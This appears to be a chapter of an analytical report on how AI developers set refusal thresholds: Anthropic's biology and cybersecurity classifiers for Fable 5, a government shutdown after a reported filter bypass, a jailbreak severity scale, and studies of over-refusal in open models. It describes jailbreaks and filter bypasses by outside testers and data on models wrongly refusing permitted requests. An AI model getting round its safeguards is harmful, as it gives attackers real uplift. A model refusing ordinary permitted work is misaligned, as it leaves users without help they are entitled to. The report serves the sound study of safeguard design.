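Most of the evidence against CB-2 concerned the model's judgement. The model recombined published ideas well but rarely produced a new one. It preferred complicated designs to simple ones that were more likely to work, and it carried out plans after noticing flaws in them. Nobody tested its biological designs in a laboratory before launch, so Anthropic could not tell whether they would work. Anthropic concluded that the model could probably speed up an expert team and improve its chances, without replacing most world-class experts. It rated the catastrophic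 risk from novel weapons "low, but higher than for any previous model", with significant uncertainty.

Anthropic revised the CB-2 threshold on 26 May, two weeks before the launch, and said the change was meant "to better track the threat model of concern" (Anthropic, 2026). Under the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose such changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The earlier wording covered AI that could "significantly help" threat actors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). In June Anthropic wrote that the unprotected model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", so the model may well have crossed the old threshold.

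In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) thinks that replacing scarce experts is a reasonable main scenario but worries about looking only at that one. Mowshowitz also no longer takes such thresholds literally, and expects the developer to adjust a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act as if an obviously risky model had crossed it even when the model does not formally meet it.

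Fable 5 fits the second prediction. Anthropic decided that the model had not reached CB-2, then gave it roughly the filter that the policy plans for CB-2. The decision therefore probably made little difference to biology users, but it may have mattered more for security. Anthropic recommends that the industry protect models at CB-2 with defences that would stop even well-resourced attackers from stealing them. The company conceded in June that a determined state could have a significant chance of gaining access to the unprotected model, for example by theft.

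### Blocking nearly all of biology

Anthropic's earlier models blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. At the launch on 9 June, Anthropic said it was no longer certain this was enough. It was concerned that well-resourced attackers would seek help with highly risky research, and its models had become better at real scientific work. For example, they outperformed software built for protein tasks at predicting how a genetic change would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy. The same skill might help someone design a dangerous virus.

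Harmful and harmless biology projects also look alike. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. Anthropic also gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. A competent attacker can describe a weapons project as this kind of research, and a classifier that looks for harmful intent may miss it. A classifier that looks for biology is probably harder to evade, because it is difficult to get useful help with a virus without mentioning one. OpenAI's topic classifier has the same advantage, but OpenAI uses it only to decide which conversations need a closer check. Anthropic's launch filter moved users to another model based on little more than the topic.

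The other reason was speed. Anthropic estimated that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the general release by weeks or months. It chose to launch with a filter that was too broad, which burdened biologists but let people in other fields, such as programmers and lawyers, use Fable 5 sooner. Waiting would also have cost Anthropic revenue. Under the policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer is responsible for approving deployment decisions, but in its announcements Anthropic attributes the choice of filter only to the company.

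The launch figure of less than 5% of sessions covers all of Fable 5's filters, including those for cybersecurity and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one, so biology's share was smaller. A total block on biology would be consistent with that figure if the topic was rare enough. For example, if biology came up in 3% of sessions, Anthropic could have blocked all of them and stayed under 5%, provided the other filters added less than 2%.

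### What a fallback costs

In Anthropic's own apps, a blocked biology question went to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, and the user saw a notice. A wrong block therefore did less harm, because the user lost only the difference between the two models' answers. In the earlier cost example, a wrong block cost $10 and a miss $1,000, which gave a cutoff of about 1 in 100. If the older model's answer is worth 80% as much, a wrong block costs $2 and the cutoff falls to about 1 in 500. A developer with a good fallback can therefore justify a much stricter filter. The older model also has its own, narrower weapons filter, so it does not simply answer any request for help with a weapon that is passed to it.

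The saving depended on how people accessed the model. Developers who connected their own software to Fable 5 had a fallback only if they had set one up. Without one, they received a refusal and a reason code, so the same block cost them the full $10.

A fallback can also affect more than one answer. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, when a conversation with Opus 5 or its successor, Opus 5.5, switches to a less capable model, it stays on that model until the user changes it back. It may then switch again, because the question that triggered the filter is still in the conversation. A researcher who asks one blocked question at the start of a long session could lose the better model for most of it.

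### The safety margin

Anthropic illustrates its filter with a diagram that orders requests from left to right as clearly harmless, very likely harmless, dual-use, and clearly harmful. The classifier blocks everything to the right of a boundary. A perfect classifier could have its boundary exactly where dual-use requests begin. Anthropic puts the boundary further left, and the requests between those two points are the safety margin.

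The margin allows for the classifier's mistakes. In an invented example, dual-use questions start at 0.6 on a scale of risk, and the classifier can misjudge a question by up to 0.2. A cutoff of 0.4 catches every dual-use question but also blocks many harmless ones that score between 0.4 and 0.6. If retraining halves the error to 0.1, a cutoff of 0.5 still catches every dual-use question and blocks fewer harmless ones. So a developer can shrink the margin without missing more dual-use questions, but only by as much as the classifier's error has fallen. At launch, the margin covered most harmless biology questions.

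### The August revision

Over the following weeks, Anthropic's staff rewrote the classifier's constitution, describing harmless uses in detail, and asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. They then produced training data from the new constitution and retrained the classifier. Anthropic announced the resulting 85% drop in biology fallbacks on 7 August but did not name who had approved the change.

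| Kind of question | At launch in June | After 7 August |
|---|---|---|
| Lab results, symptoms, learning about biology | Mostly went to the older model | Fable 5 usually answers |
| Clinical questions from health professionals | Mostly went to the older model | Fable 5 answers more of them |
| Virology, toxicology, molecular design | Went to the older model | Still fall back, now to the less capable Opus 5 |
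| Professional research and drug development | Went to the older model | Dual-use questions still fall back, now to Opus 5 |

The 85% also gives a rough idea of how imprecise the launch filter was. If the new filter still catches everything Anthropic wants to block, at most 15 of every 100 launch fallbacks involved dual-use or harmful requests, and the rest involved harmless questions, such as people asking about their cholesterol.

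The update fixed most of the problem for patients and students but changed very little for virologists. Anthropic's launch post helps explain why working biologists objected. In it, Anthropic reported that its protein designers had sped up parts of drug design about tenfold with Mythos 5, and that 9 of 14 protein targets had yielded strong drug candidates. Biologists outside the company who tried the same work on Fable 5 got answers from Opus 4.8 instead.

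Anthropic wrote that it had known the launch filter would frustrate legitimate biology users. It argued that misuse in biology could be catastrophic, and said it would keep narrowing the filter and give vetted researchers separate access. In August it conceded that Fable 5 "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development".

### Did the tolerance change, or the classifier?

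An 85% drop could come from a more accurate classifier, a looser cutoff on the same classifier, or new rules about what to block. Anthropic credits a more accurate classifier, writing that it had become better at telling harmless questions from dual-use ones. But the new rules probably account for much of the drop, because a classifier trained to block nearly all biology is working correctly when it blocks a question about cholesterol. Anthropic mainly had to change the rules to let that question through, although a more accurate classifier made the change safer.

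Anthropic's tolerance for wrong blocks clearly fell. It had briefly accepted a very high number of them so that it could launch earlier. Its stated tolerance for harm did not change, since dual-use research was still blocked and the definition of CB-2 was the same in July as in June. Whether Anthropic accepted more risk in practice depends on whether the classifier's errors shrank as much as the margin did. If they shrank by less, more dangerous requests now get through.

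Running both versions of the filter on the same set of dual-use and harmful requests could settle this. Anthropic did check the new version, and reported that it "would still generally trigger" on such content. "Generally" could mean 99.5% of the time or 90%. If attackers each have 20 independent tries, as in the earlier example, the filter would stop about 90% of attackers at the higher rate and about 12% at the lower one.

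Anthropic published catch rates for its narrower biology filter in 2025. For Fable 5's cybersecurity filter, it reported that outsiders had spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. Neither the June nor the August announcement has a comparable figure for biology. Outside testers have examined the June launch filter, but testing only that version cannot show what Anthropic gave up in August.

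Records of actual misuse provide only limited evidence of how well the filter works. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including some biological misuse. Only one of the cases involved a Fable or Mythos-class model. A strong filter could explain this, but so could the fact that Fable 5 was on general release for less than three of those nine months. The count also leaves out any misuse that Anthropic failed to notice.

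### The August Risk Report

Anthropic published a Risk Report on 14 August, a week after it narrowed the filter. But the report covers the period up to 15 July, when the broad launch filter was still in place. The Trust can demand an outside review of these reports but had not done so, according to The Next Web.

The most serious disclosure about biology was that, from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biology classifiers did not run on traffic from the contractors who rate and test its models. An internal setting, unrelated to the cutoffs, had switched off both blocking and logging. About 50,000 people had this access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside firms had vetted the contractors, but many of those firms could not have screened out even an amateur trying to make a known weapon.

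Anthropic later had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, read every message the contractors had sent. Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 conversations as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from red-teaming. Staff read the 62 and found no clear misuse, although a handful of the conversations they reviewed were potentially dual-use. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, but it also thinks the discovery makes it more likely that similar gaps exist.

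A developer that calculates its risk from a measured catch rate of, say, 99% assumes that every request passes through the filter. An attacker who got a job with one of these firms would have avoided the filter entirely, so the catch rate for their requests would have been zero. Anthropic corrected its February rating of the risk from "very low" to "low" because it had overlooked this way around the filter, not because any cutoff had changed.

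The correction didn't violate the policy, which aims only for risk that is "reliably low". It is hard to tell how large the correction was, because the biology ratings have no strict definitions. Mowshowitz makes the same criticism of the report's separate rating for misaligned AI, saying that the lack of strict definitions for "low" and "very low" makes the conclusion "kind of vibey". If "very low" meant less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe a year and "low" meant less than 1 in 1,000, readers would know that the estimate might have risen tenfold.

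### Later models

Anthropic has since kept the biology setting much the same while its models have improved. The *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, again places the model above CB-1 and below CB-2, "with some uncertainty", and reports the same biological safeguards as for Fable 5. The unrestricted version of Fable 5.1 scored best on most of Anthropic's life science tests. As in the harm-budget example, keeping the same filter on a more capable model probably means accepting more harm.

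Anthropic has also extended the setting to a second line of models by giving Opus 5.5 a filter similar to Fable 5's. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design now fall back from Opus 5.5 to Opus 5, a less capable model that answers most biology questions itself. Anthropic says that, as of September 2026, biology was among the categories with the lowest false positive rates, but gives no figure. Many scientists could still be blocked even if the rate is low, because the new rules count blocking dual-use virology as correct.

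## Claude Fable 5 and cybersecurity questions

Anthropic chose when to loosen Fable 5's biology filter, but it had to tighten the cybersecurity filter within a month of launch because the US government would not accept a bypass that Anthropic considered minor. The government could not adjust the filter itself, so it imposed export controls. Anthropic then took the model offline for everyone until it had retrained a classifier.

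The filter was already strict at launch. Anthropic's separate policy for cyberattacks, the Frontier Compliance Framework, has two risk tiers. A Tier 1 model gives meaningful help with known attack techniques but still needs people to complete a large operation. A Tier 2 model can run an operation entirely by itself and develop new methods. In the June system card, Anthropic placed the model behind Fable 5 in Tier 1 but added the new filter anyway because the model had done so well on hacking tests. The threshold came more from a judgement about those results than from the tier.

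### Four kinds of cyber request

In early July Anthropic published a list of what the filter is supposed to block, divided into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware; sabotaging a water or power system | Block all of it |
| High-risk dual-use | Penetration testing (attacking a system to test its security); writing an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known legitimate users |
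| Low-risk dual-use | Scanning publicly accessible systems; finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign | Debugging; installing security patches | Allow, although some blocks will happen by mistake |

Answering prohibited requests would help attackers far more than defenders, though some of these requests have defensive uses. Security teams regularly practise evading antivirus software, for example, but Anthropic blocks help with this because evasion is so common in real attacks.

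Many security professionals routinely do high-risk dual-use work. A penetration tester and a criminal may type the same request, and the difference is whether the system's owner has consented to the attack. A classifier usually can't verify this consent, so Anthropic blocks both requests.

Anthropic also deliberately blocks many low-risk requests, as part of the safety margin, so that fewer high-risk ones get through. The filter's precision therefore depends on what counts as a correct block, as with OpenAI's biology monitor. Suppose 1,000 blocked requests include 100 prohibited or high-risk ones, 600 low-risk ones and 300 benign ones. Precision is 10% if only the first group counts and 70% if the low-risk group counts too.

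Searching for vulnerabilities, the flaws that attackers exploit, is high-risk dual use if other widely available models could not easily find the flaw, and low-risk dual use if they could. Anthropic reasons that once many models can find a flaw, letting Fable 5 find it too helps defenders more than attackers. This is a marginal-risk standard, so the boundary moves whenever any company releases a better model. The standard must also be hard to apply, because the classifier has to judge how difficult a flaw is to find while the model is still looking for it.

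### The filter on an exploit-writing benchmark

ExploitBench tests how far a model can get towards a working exploit. The model receives a vulnerable version of V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and tries to attack it. Anthropic used 41 flaws, with five attempts at each under two sets of instructions, which makes 410 runs. Each run could last up to 300 turns, where a turn is roughly one step of the model's work. Fable 5's filter flagged 407 of the runs, after 27 turns on average. Without the filter, the same model exploited more than half of the flaws to run arbitrary code.

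The filter therefore almost always detects a sustained attempt to write a browser exploit, at least when the attempt is undisguised. But detection takes a while. By turn 27 the model may have worked out a good deal about the flaw, and an attacker could keep that work. On most interfaces, the older Opus 4.8 then takes over. With its own safeguards off, Opus 4.8 reached about 40% of the benchmark's milestones, compared with 78% for the model behind Fable 5.

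The result shows almost nothing about ordinary use, because every run was an attempt to write an exploit. A filter that blocked every request would have scored 410 out of 410. ExploitBench cannot distinguish a filter that wrongly flags 1% of harmless coding sessions from one that flags 0.1%, a difference programmers would notice. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* mentions one researcher who triggered the filter by asking for secure code, which Anthropic lists as benign.

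Other tests measured how well the filter withstands attempts to fool it. Anthropic built an automated attacker that could take up to 400 turns on a task and go back whenever the filter blocked it. It completed 57% of its tasks against Opus 4.8's standard safeguards and 5% against Fable 5's. Trajectory Labs, an outside firm, found a jailbreak that got Opus 4.8, running with a filter much like Fable 5's, to exploit a Firefox flaw. The firm had developed the jailbreak method against an earlier version of the filter and needed five days to adapt the method.

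The UK AI Security Institute got further in less time. Within a few hours, its testers had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of an attack, but not reliably to complete a long one. The institute called these results interim and warned against using the times to judge the filter's strength.

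Anthropic said it expected the filter to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. This standard is more definite than "robust", but whether the filter met it depends on whether answering single questions counts as a failure. Anthropic published the institute's findings in the system card and released the model the same day, so it was evidently prepared to tolerate a partial jailbreak.

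### Export controls in June 2026

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June. On 12 June the government ordered it to cut off foreign nationals inside and outside the United States. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted after learning of a report from Amazon. Researchers there had found a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards and led it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

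The government has explained much less. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government had not disclosed the order, which Anthropic said cited national security authorities. When the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". In that statement, quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, he did not mention any standard that the model had failed in June or passed since.

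Most of what is public about Amazon's role comes from Anthropic and the press. Tech Times' *Amazon Triggered Claude Fable 5 Shutdown* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, personally alerted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Amazon is Anthropic's largest investor and hosts its models, so it stood to lose money from a shutdown and probably did not raise the alarm lightly.

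At first it was unclear which jailbreak had alarmed the government. SiliconANGLE (2026) considered the UK institute's jailbreak, which had been public since launch day, before pointing to the Journal's report about Amazon. The UK jailbreak looks at least as serious as Amazon's in the published descriptions, since it sometimes produced several steps of an attack, but it led to no reported order. The government therefore does not seem to have applied a fixed threshold, although officials may have known more about Amazon's findings than Anthropic has disclosed.

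On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* attributes the end of the 18-day standoff to a single filter, which Anthropic had tuned to block the technique in Amazon's report. During those 18 days, nobody could use Fable 5, even for work unrelated to cybersecurity.

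The retrained classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic adds that in the remaining cases the model may reveal something, but not enough to help an attacker. The 99% figure applies only to this known technique, and the classifier could do much worse against a new one.

The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic didn't publish the size of the increase, but even a small one matters for AI agents that make hundreds of requests in one job. Many more people use these models for programming than for virology, so this change probably hindered more people than the biology filter did.

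Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, so officials can test both before a broad release. It will notify officials of significant jailbreaks and share the fixes for testing. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the result a "fragile truce". These promises could prevent another sudden shutdown, but they do not specify how strong a filter must be.

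### Could weaker models do the same?

Anthropic's main defence was that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. It found that many less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025.

If that is right, blocking the technique did very little for security. Fable 5 sends a blocked request to Opus 4.8, which could find the same flaws. The new classifier would mainly change which model answers, while also blocking some harmless coding requests.

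But the comparison covers only the flaws that Amazon's researchers happened to report, and someone using the same technique on harder targets might have got results that weaker models could not match. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capability unique to its strongest models, but showing that for every target would take far more testing than checking one report. Finding a flaw can also be easier when the tester already knows which code contains one, and Anthropic does not describe in its post how much the other models were told.

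Anthropic also argued that the bypass had only reached into the safety margin, where requests are very unlikely to be harmful. It described the work involved as routine and defensive. That fits the vulnerability finding better than the exploit demonstration. Exploit development is on Anthropic's own high-risk list, and the company says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. (Researchers do often write a short demonstration to prove that a flaw is real, so the code may have been harmless in practice.)

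The dispute shows a drawback of a wide margin. When a bypass stays inside the margin, Anthropic considers the margin to have worked, because the dangerous requests beyond it are still blocked, but an outsider sees a model answering a request that its developer meant to block. A wider margin allows more of these harmless failures to be found. A government that treats each one as a breach will demand a stricter filter, which widens the margin again.

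Anthropic and the Commerce Department seem to have disagreed more about how much risk to tolerate than about how strong the filter was. Anthropic reports that researchers at the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. If so, the department's own specialists thought well of the filter in place when the department shut the model down.

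### A severity scale for bypasses

To avoid repeating the argument, Anthropic began drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The July draft scores a jailbreak on four axes:

- capability gain, or how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
- breadth, or how many different targets and tasks it works on
- ease of weaponization, or how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into an attack
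- discoverability, or how easily an attacker could obtain the technique

The sum of the scores determines one of five Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). A publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many kinds of attack is CJS-4, while a database attack example found in common tutorials is CJS-0 (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*). Assessors can raise a level if the formula seems to understate the danger, but they cannot lower it.

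Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below, so adding scores works like multiplying the underlying risks. If each extra point meant three times the danger, a jailbreak that scored two points higher than another on breadth and one point higher on discoverability would be 27 times as dangerous. The uplift model in the earlier safety case also multiplies its factors, so its result is zero if any factor is zero. The draft has a similar rule for capability gain. If that score is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

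Anthropic plans to use the scale as an escalation trigger, matching its response to a jailbreak's severity. So far it has committed to a specific response only for the most severe class, where it will start deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it confirms the severity. Its example of that class is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks. A response triggered only at that point would come too late to prevent the first attack. The draft also doesn't propose a level at which a government should restrict a model, which was the question in June.

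Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw in December 2021, when it became public and (Anthropic assumes) no other tool could find it, the capability gain would have been large and the jailbreak severe. If a jailbroken model did the same thing today, the jailbreak would be CJS-0, because every scanner detects Log4Shell and the gain would be zero.

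This result is sensible for one old flaw, because rushing to block it today would annoy users and protect almost nobody. But the example also shows that a rating goes out of date as other tools improve. An old CJS-3 might no longer justify the false positives its fix causes, so Anthropic would have to rescore old jailbreaks to know when it could relax a filter.

A moving baseline can also hide a rise in total risk, as can comparing each new model with a rival's. If someone jailbroke three equally capable models, assessors could give each jailbreak a capability gain of zero because the other two models can already do the same. Assessors could avoid this by measuring the gain against the tools available on a fixed date, but they would eventually rate trivial jailbreaks as severe.

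Scoring an unfamiliar flaw also takes time, because someone has to test what other models can do with it. In June, Anthropic spent about two weeks reviewing Amazon's report and the evidence with the government and other partners. By Anthropic's account, the capability gain was close to zero, and the bypass would probably have rated CJS-0 or CJS-1. The government had responded to the bypass with the strongest measure it took against any model that month. A shared scale would have helped only if officials had accepted Anthropic's choice of baseline and been willing to wait for the test results.

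### Opus 5 and the later Fable models

Anthropic soon began to loosen the filter. It says Opus 5, released later that summer, has the same cyber safeguards as Fable 5, except that any user can ask it to look for vulnerabilities in source code, the text that programmers write. The filter still blocks such searches in compiled programs, the form in which most commercial software reaches its users. The distinction makes sense because defenders normally have their own software's source code, while an attacker may have only the compiled program. But it doesn't separate defenders from attackers when the software is open source, because anyone can read the code.

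SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic expected about 85% fewer interventions on Opus 5 than on Fable 5. This forecast is separate from the 85% fall in Fable 5's biology fallbacks that August. If the source-code rule accounts for most of the expected drop, a large majority of Fable 5's interventions involved people looking for flaws in code or doing something the classifier mislabeled as that.

Part of the justification is that Opus 5 is less dangerous. It finds vulnerabilities at a rate close to Mythos 5's but is much worse at exploiting them, and Anthropic says it avoided training the model on offensive tasks. Unlike the 2025 weapons filters, this setting depended on what the model could do. However, Anthropic relaxed the rule for vulnerability finding, the one skill in which Opus 5 nearly matched Mythos 5. That skill was also most of what Amazon's bypass had unlocked. If the flaws found through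 the bypass were in source code, the government shut down Fable 5 in June largely over something that Anthropic offered to every Opus 5 user a few weeks later.

Fable 5.1 followed in September with the same exception for source code. Anthropic says the new model's filter otherwise aims to block the same risky exchanges as Fable 5's. The change is consistent with the July categories, because once Opus 5 was widely available, there were fewer flaws that other models couldn't find. But Opus 5 is Anthropic's own product, so the company changed the baseline that determines what Fable may do by releasing it. The unrestricted version of Fable 5.1 also substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all the cyber tests Anthropic reported, so it may still find flaws in source code that no other public model would.

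Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next version on 9 November. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that in early testing Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, with cybersecurity blocks down about 60% and biology blocks down about 40%. If those were the only two kinds of block, cybersecurity made up about three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks, since 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% = 55%. The percentages are rounded and Fable has other filters, so the true share could differ somewhat.

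Fable 5.2 still blocks penetration testing and exploit generation, and Anthropic says its safeguards are as robust as those on Fable 5.1. That is plausible if the classifier has become better at recognising harmless work, but confirming it would require catch rates for both versions, as with the August biology update.

The model behind the filter has also improved, so each harmful request it misses could do more damage than before. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, found that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the results of Mythos 5.1 in its searches for vulnerabilities. A programmer whose harmless request is blocked also loses more now, because cybersecurity requests still fall back to Opus 4.8, as they did in June.

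## Refusals trained into the model, compared across models

Anthropic could tighten or loosen Fable 5's filters by retraining a classifier that runs alongside the model. A model that people download and run themselves often has no such filter, so its refusals come only from its training. With no score to compare with a cutoff, the developer has to influence the refusal threshold indirectly through training and then measure the result.

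### Rules, examples and rewards

Developers usually start from written rules. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, and has more detailed policies for particular harms. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI rewrote its policy on illegal activity. The old test was whether the user sought advice or instructions for wrongdoing, and the new test is whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to harm. A model may therefore describe common methods of car theft in general terms but may not teach someone how to carry them out.

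Rules like these leave a lot to interpretation. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated hundreds of thousands of requests that set two legitimate values against each other. They then had three AI models judge whether five OpenAI models followed OpenAI's own spec. In a random sample of 1,000 requests, the judges flagged at least one of the five models for violating the spec about 24% of the time, but any two judges agreed only about 70% of the time. If capable models often disagree about whether an answer follows the rules, training on those rules probably won't produce a precise threshold.

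The developer also chooses the mix of training examples, which pairs harmful requests with refusals and harmless ones with helpful answers. *RISA* (Chang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which a little safety data made models safer, but too much made them refuse safe requests. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) suggests that this may happen when words like "killing" appear mostly in examples that end in a refusal, so the model learns to refuse whenever it sees them.

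Developers can also shape refusals through reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and training strengthens the ones that score well. One method, Safe RLHF, scores helpfulness and harm separately, then maximises helpfulness while keeping harm under a limit. The limit applies to a harm score that another model gives to answers during training. It resembles a stated risk tolerance because it is a number, but nobody has a formula for converting the harm score into incidents or refusals.

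### Safe partial answers

OpenAI used to train its models either to answer fully or to refuse, depending on what the user seemed to intend. Yuan and colleagues show the weakness of this approach with a question about igniting a firework compound from a distance. OpenAI's o3 gave full calculations when the question was worded like an engineering exercise but refused when the wording was slightly more suspicious, although both versions asked for the same information.

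With GPT-5, OpenAI switched to safe completions, which judge the answer rather than the user. Training examples first teach the model to choose between a direct answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. Reinforcement learning then scores each answer:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. An answer can be helpful by doing the task or by offering good alternatives. An answer that severely violates the policy scores 0 for safety.

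Suppose, using invented figures, that a full answer to a dual-use question scores 1 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, a general answer scores 0.6 and 1, and a bare refusal scores 0.1 and 1. Multiplying the two scores gives rewards of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, so training favours the general answer. If a more lenient grader gave the full answer 0.7 for safety, training would favour the full answer instead. The refusal threshold therefore depends on how harshly the grader marks borderline answers.

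The formula alone can't express a very low tolerance for harm, because a catastrophic answer scores 0, barely worse than a bare refusal. If the grader gives the full answer either 1 or 0 for safety, the full answer scores higher on average than the general one as long as the chance of a 0 is below 40%. Under the earlier cost rule, a developer might want the model to hold back at a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm. To achieve that, the developer would have to write a policy that marks every such answer as unsafe, or add a separate filter, as OpenAI does for biology.

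OpenAI tested safe-completion training by training two models that differed only in their safety training and giving them about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT traffic. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use questions and about as safe on the rest, and its safe answers were more helpful. Outside reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy found it more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. GPT-5's unsafe answers were also less harmful than o3's. On biology questions, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers posed moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's, though these two models differ in many ways besides their safety training.

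Safe completions make refusal rates harder to interpret. If a developer counts partial answers as answers, the refusal rate can fall while the model withholds the same details. Refusals can also become more useful while the rate stays the same. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method that would do this by making refusals more informative without changing the model's decision to refuse.

### An audit of 21 models

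*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, May 2026) compares the results of these choices across 21 open-weight models, which anyone can download. It uses four sets of prompts. OR-Bench and XSTest contain harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, along with some that are harmful. ToxiGen contains hateful and neutral statements about demographic groups, and BOLD contains mostly harmless text openings based on Wikipedia.

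The models produced over 7.1 million answers. A judge model, Llama-3.3-70B, sorted each one as a refusal, a safe answer or an unsafe answer, and a second judge from a different developer repeated the work. Al Hasan and Biswas then calculated how often each model refused harmless prompts and how often it gave unsafe answers to toxic ones. These are some of the OR-Bench results:

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Toxic prompts answered unsafely |
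|---|---|---|
| Airavata 7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.67% | 0.46% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.26% | 4.36% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Qwen 1.5 7B | 0.85% | 4.30% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |

Al Hasan and Biswas report over-refusal rates from 0.26% to 40.70%, though their full results for 22 models go as low as 0.04%, for Mistral-7B. The two measures had almost no correlation across all the models (−0.032). Airavata, an Indian model, did badly on both and Qwen 2.5 did well on both, so a high refusal rate is poor evidence that a model is safe.

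But Airavata strongly affects that correlation. Without it, the published results give about −0.38, which would fit a modest tradeoff but could still be chance with 21 models. The Llama models also look like they show a tradeoff, since each newer one in the table refused fewer harmless prompts and gave more unsafe answers. From Qwen 1.5 to Qwen 2.5, however, unsafe answers became much rarer and over-refusal barely changed.

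Models also wrongly refused prompts about some groups more often than others. On ToxiGen, Llama 3.1 8B refused 8.61% of harmless prompts overall but 16.32% of those about Jewish people. Llama 3 8B refused to respond to a user who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish.

### Why an earlier study found a strong link

Two years earlier, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) had found almost the opposite in *OR-Bench*. They created the OR-Bench prompts and tested them on 32 models, most of them now long out of date. The models that refused a larger share of toxic prompts also refused a larger share of harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89. Cui and colleagues concluded that safety came with over-refusal in most models.

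Part of the difference comes from what each study called safe. Cui and colleagues counted how many toxic prompts a model refused, so both of their measures were refusal rates, and a model that refuses a lot of everything scores high on both. The audit counted only unsafe answers, so a model could do well by responding to a toxic prompt harmlessly, for example by correcting a false premise. Llama 3.1 8B accepted 9.0% of toxic prompts in the 2024 study but gave unsafe answers to only 0.46% in the audit. (The studies also used different judges, which may explain some of the gap.)

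The harmless prompts also differed. The 0.89 comes from a "hard" set of about 1,000 prompts, chosen because at least three leading models had refused them. Llama 3 8B refused 69.3% of that set but 6.8% of the full 80,000. The audit's narrow margins of error imply that it used the full set, where most models refuse few prompts and small differences matter less.

The choice of models probably mattered too. The 2024 study covered the main commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The audit left these out and included small regional models that vary more in how well they tell harmful requests from harmless ones. A model that is poor at this can make both errors often, which weakens the correlation. The choice of statistic also makes a difference. Cui and colleagues used a rank correlation, which is less sensitive to outliers. A rank correlation of the audit's published results is about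 −0.32. A tradeoff would produce a negative correlation here because the audit measured harm rather than safety.

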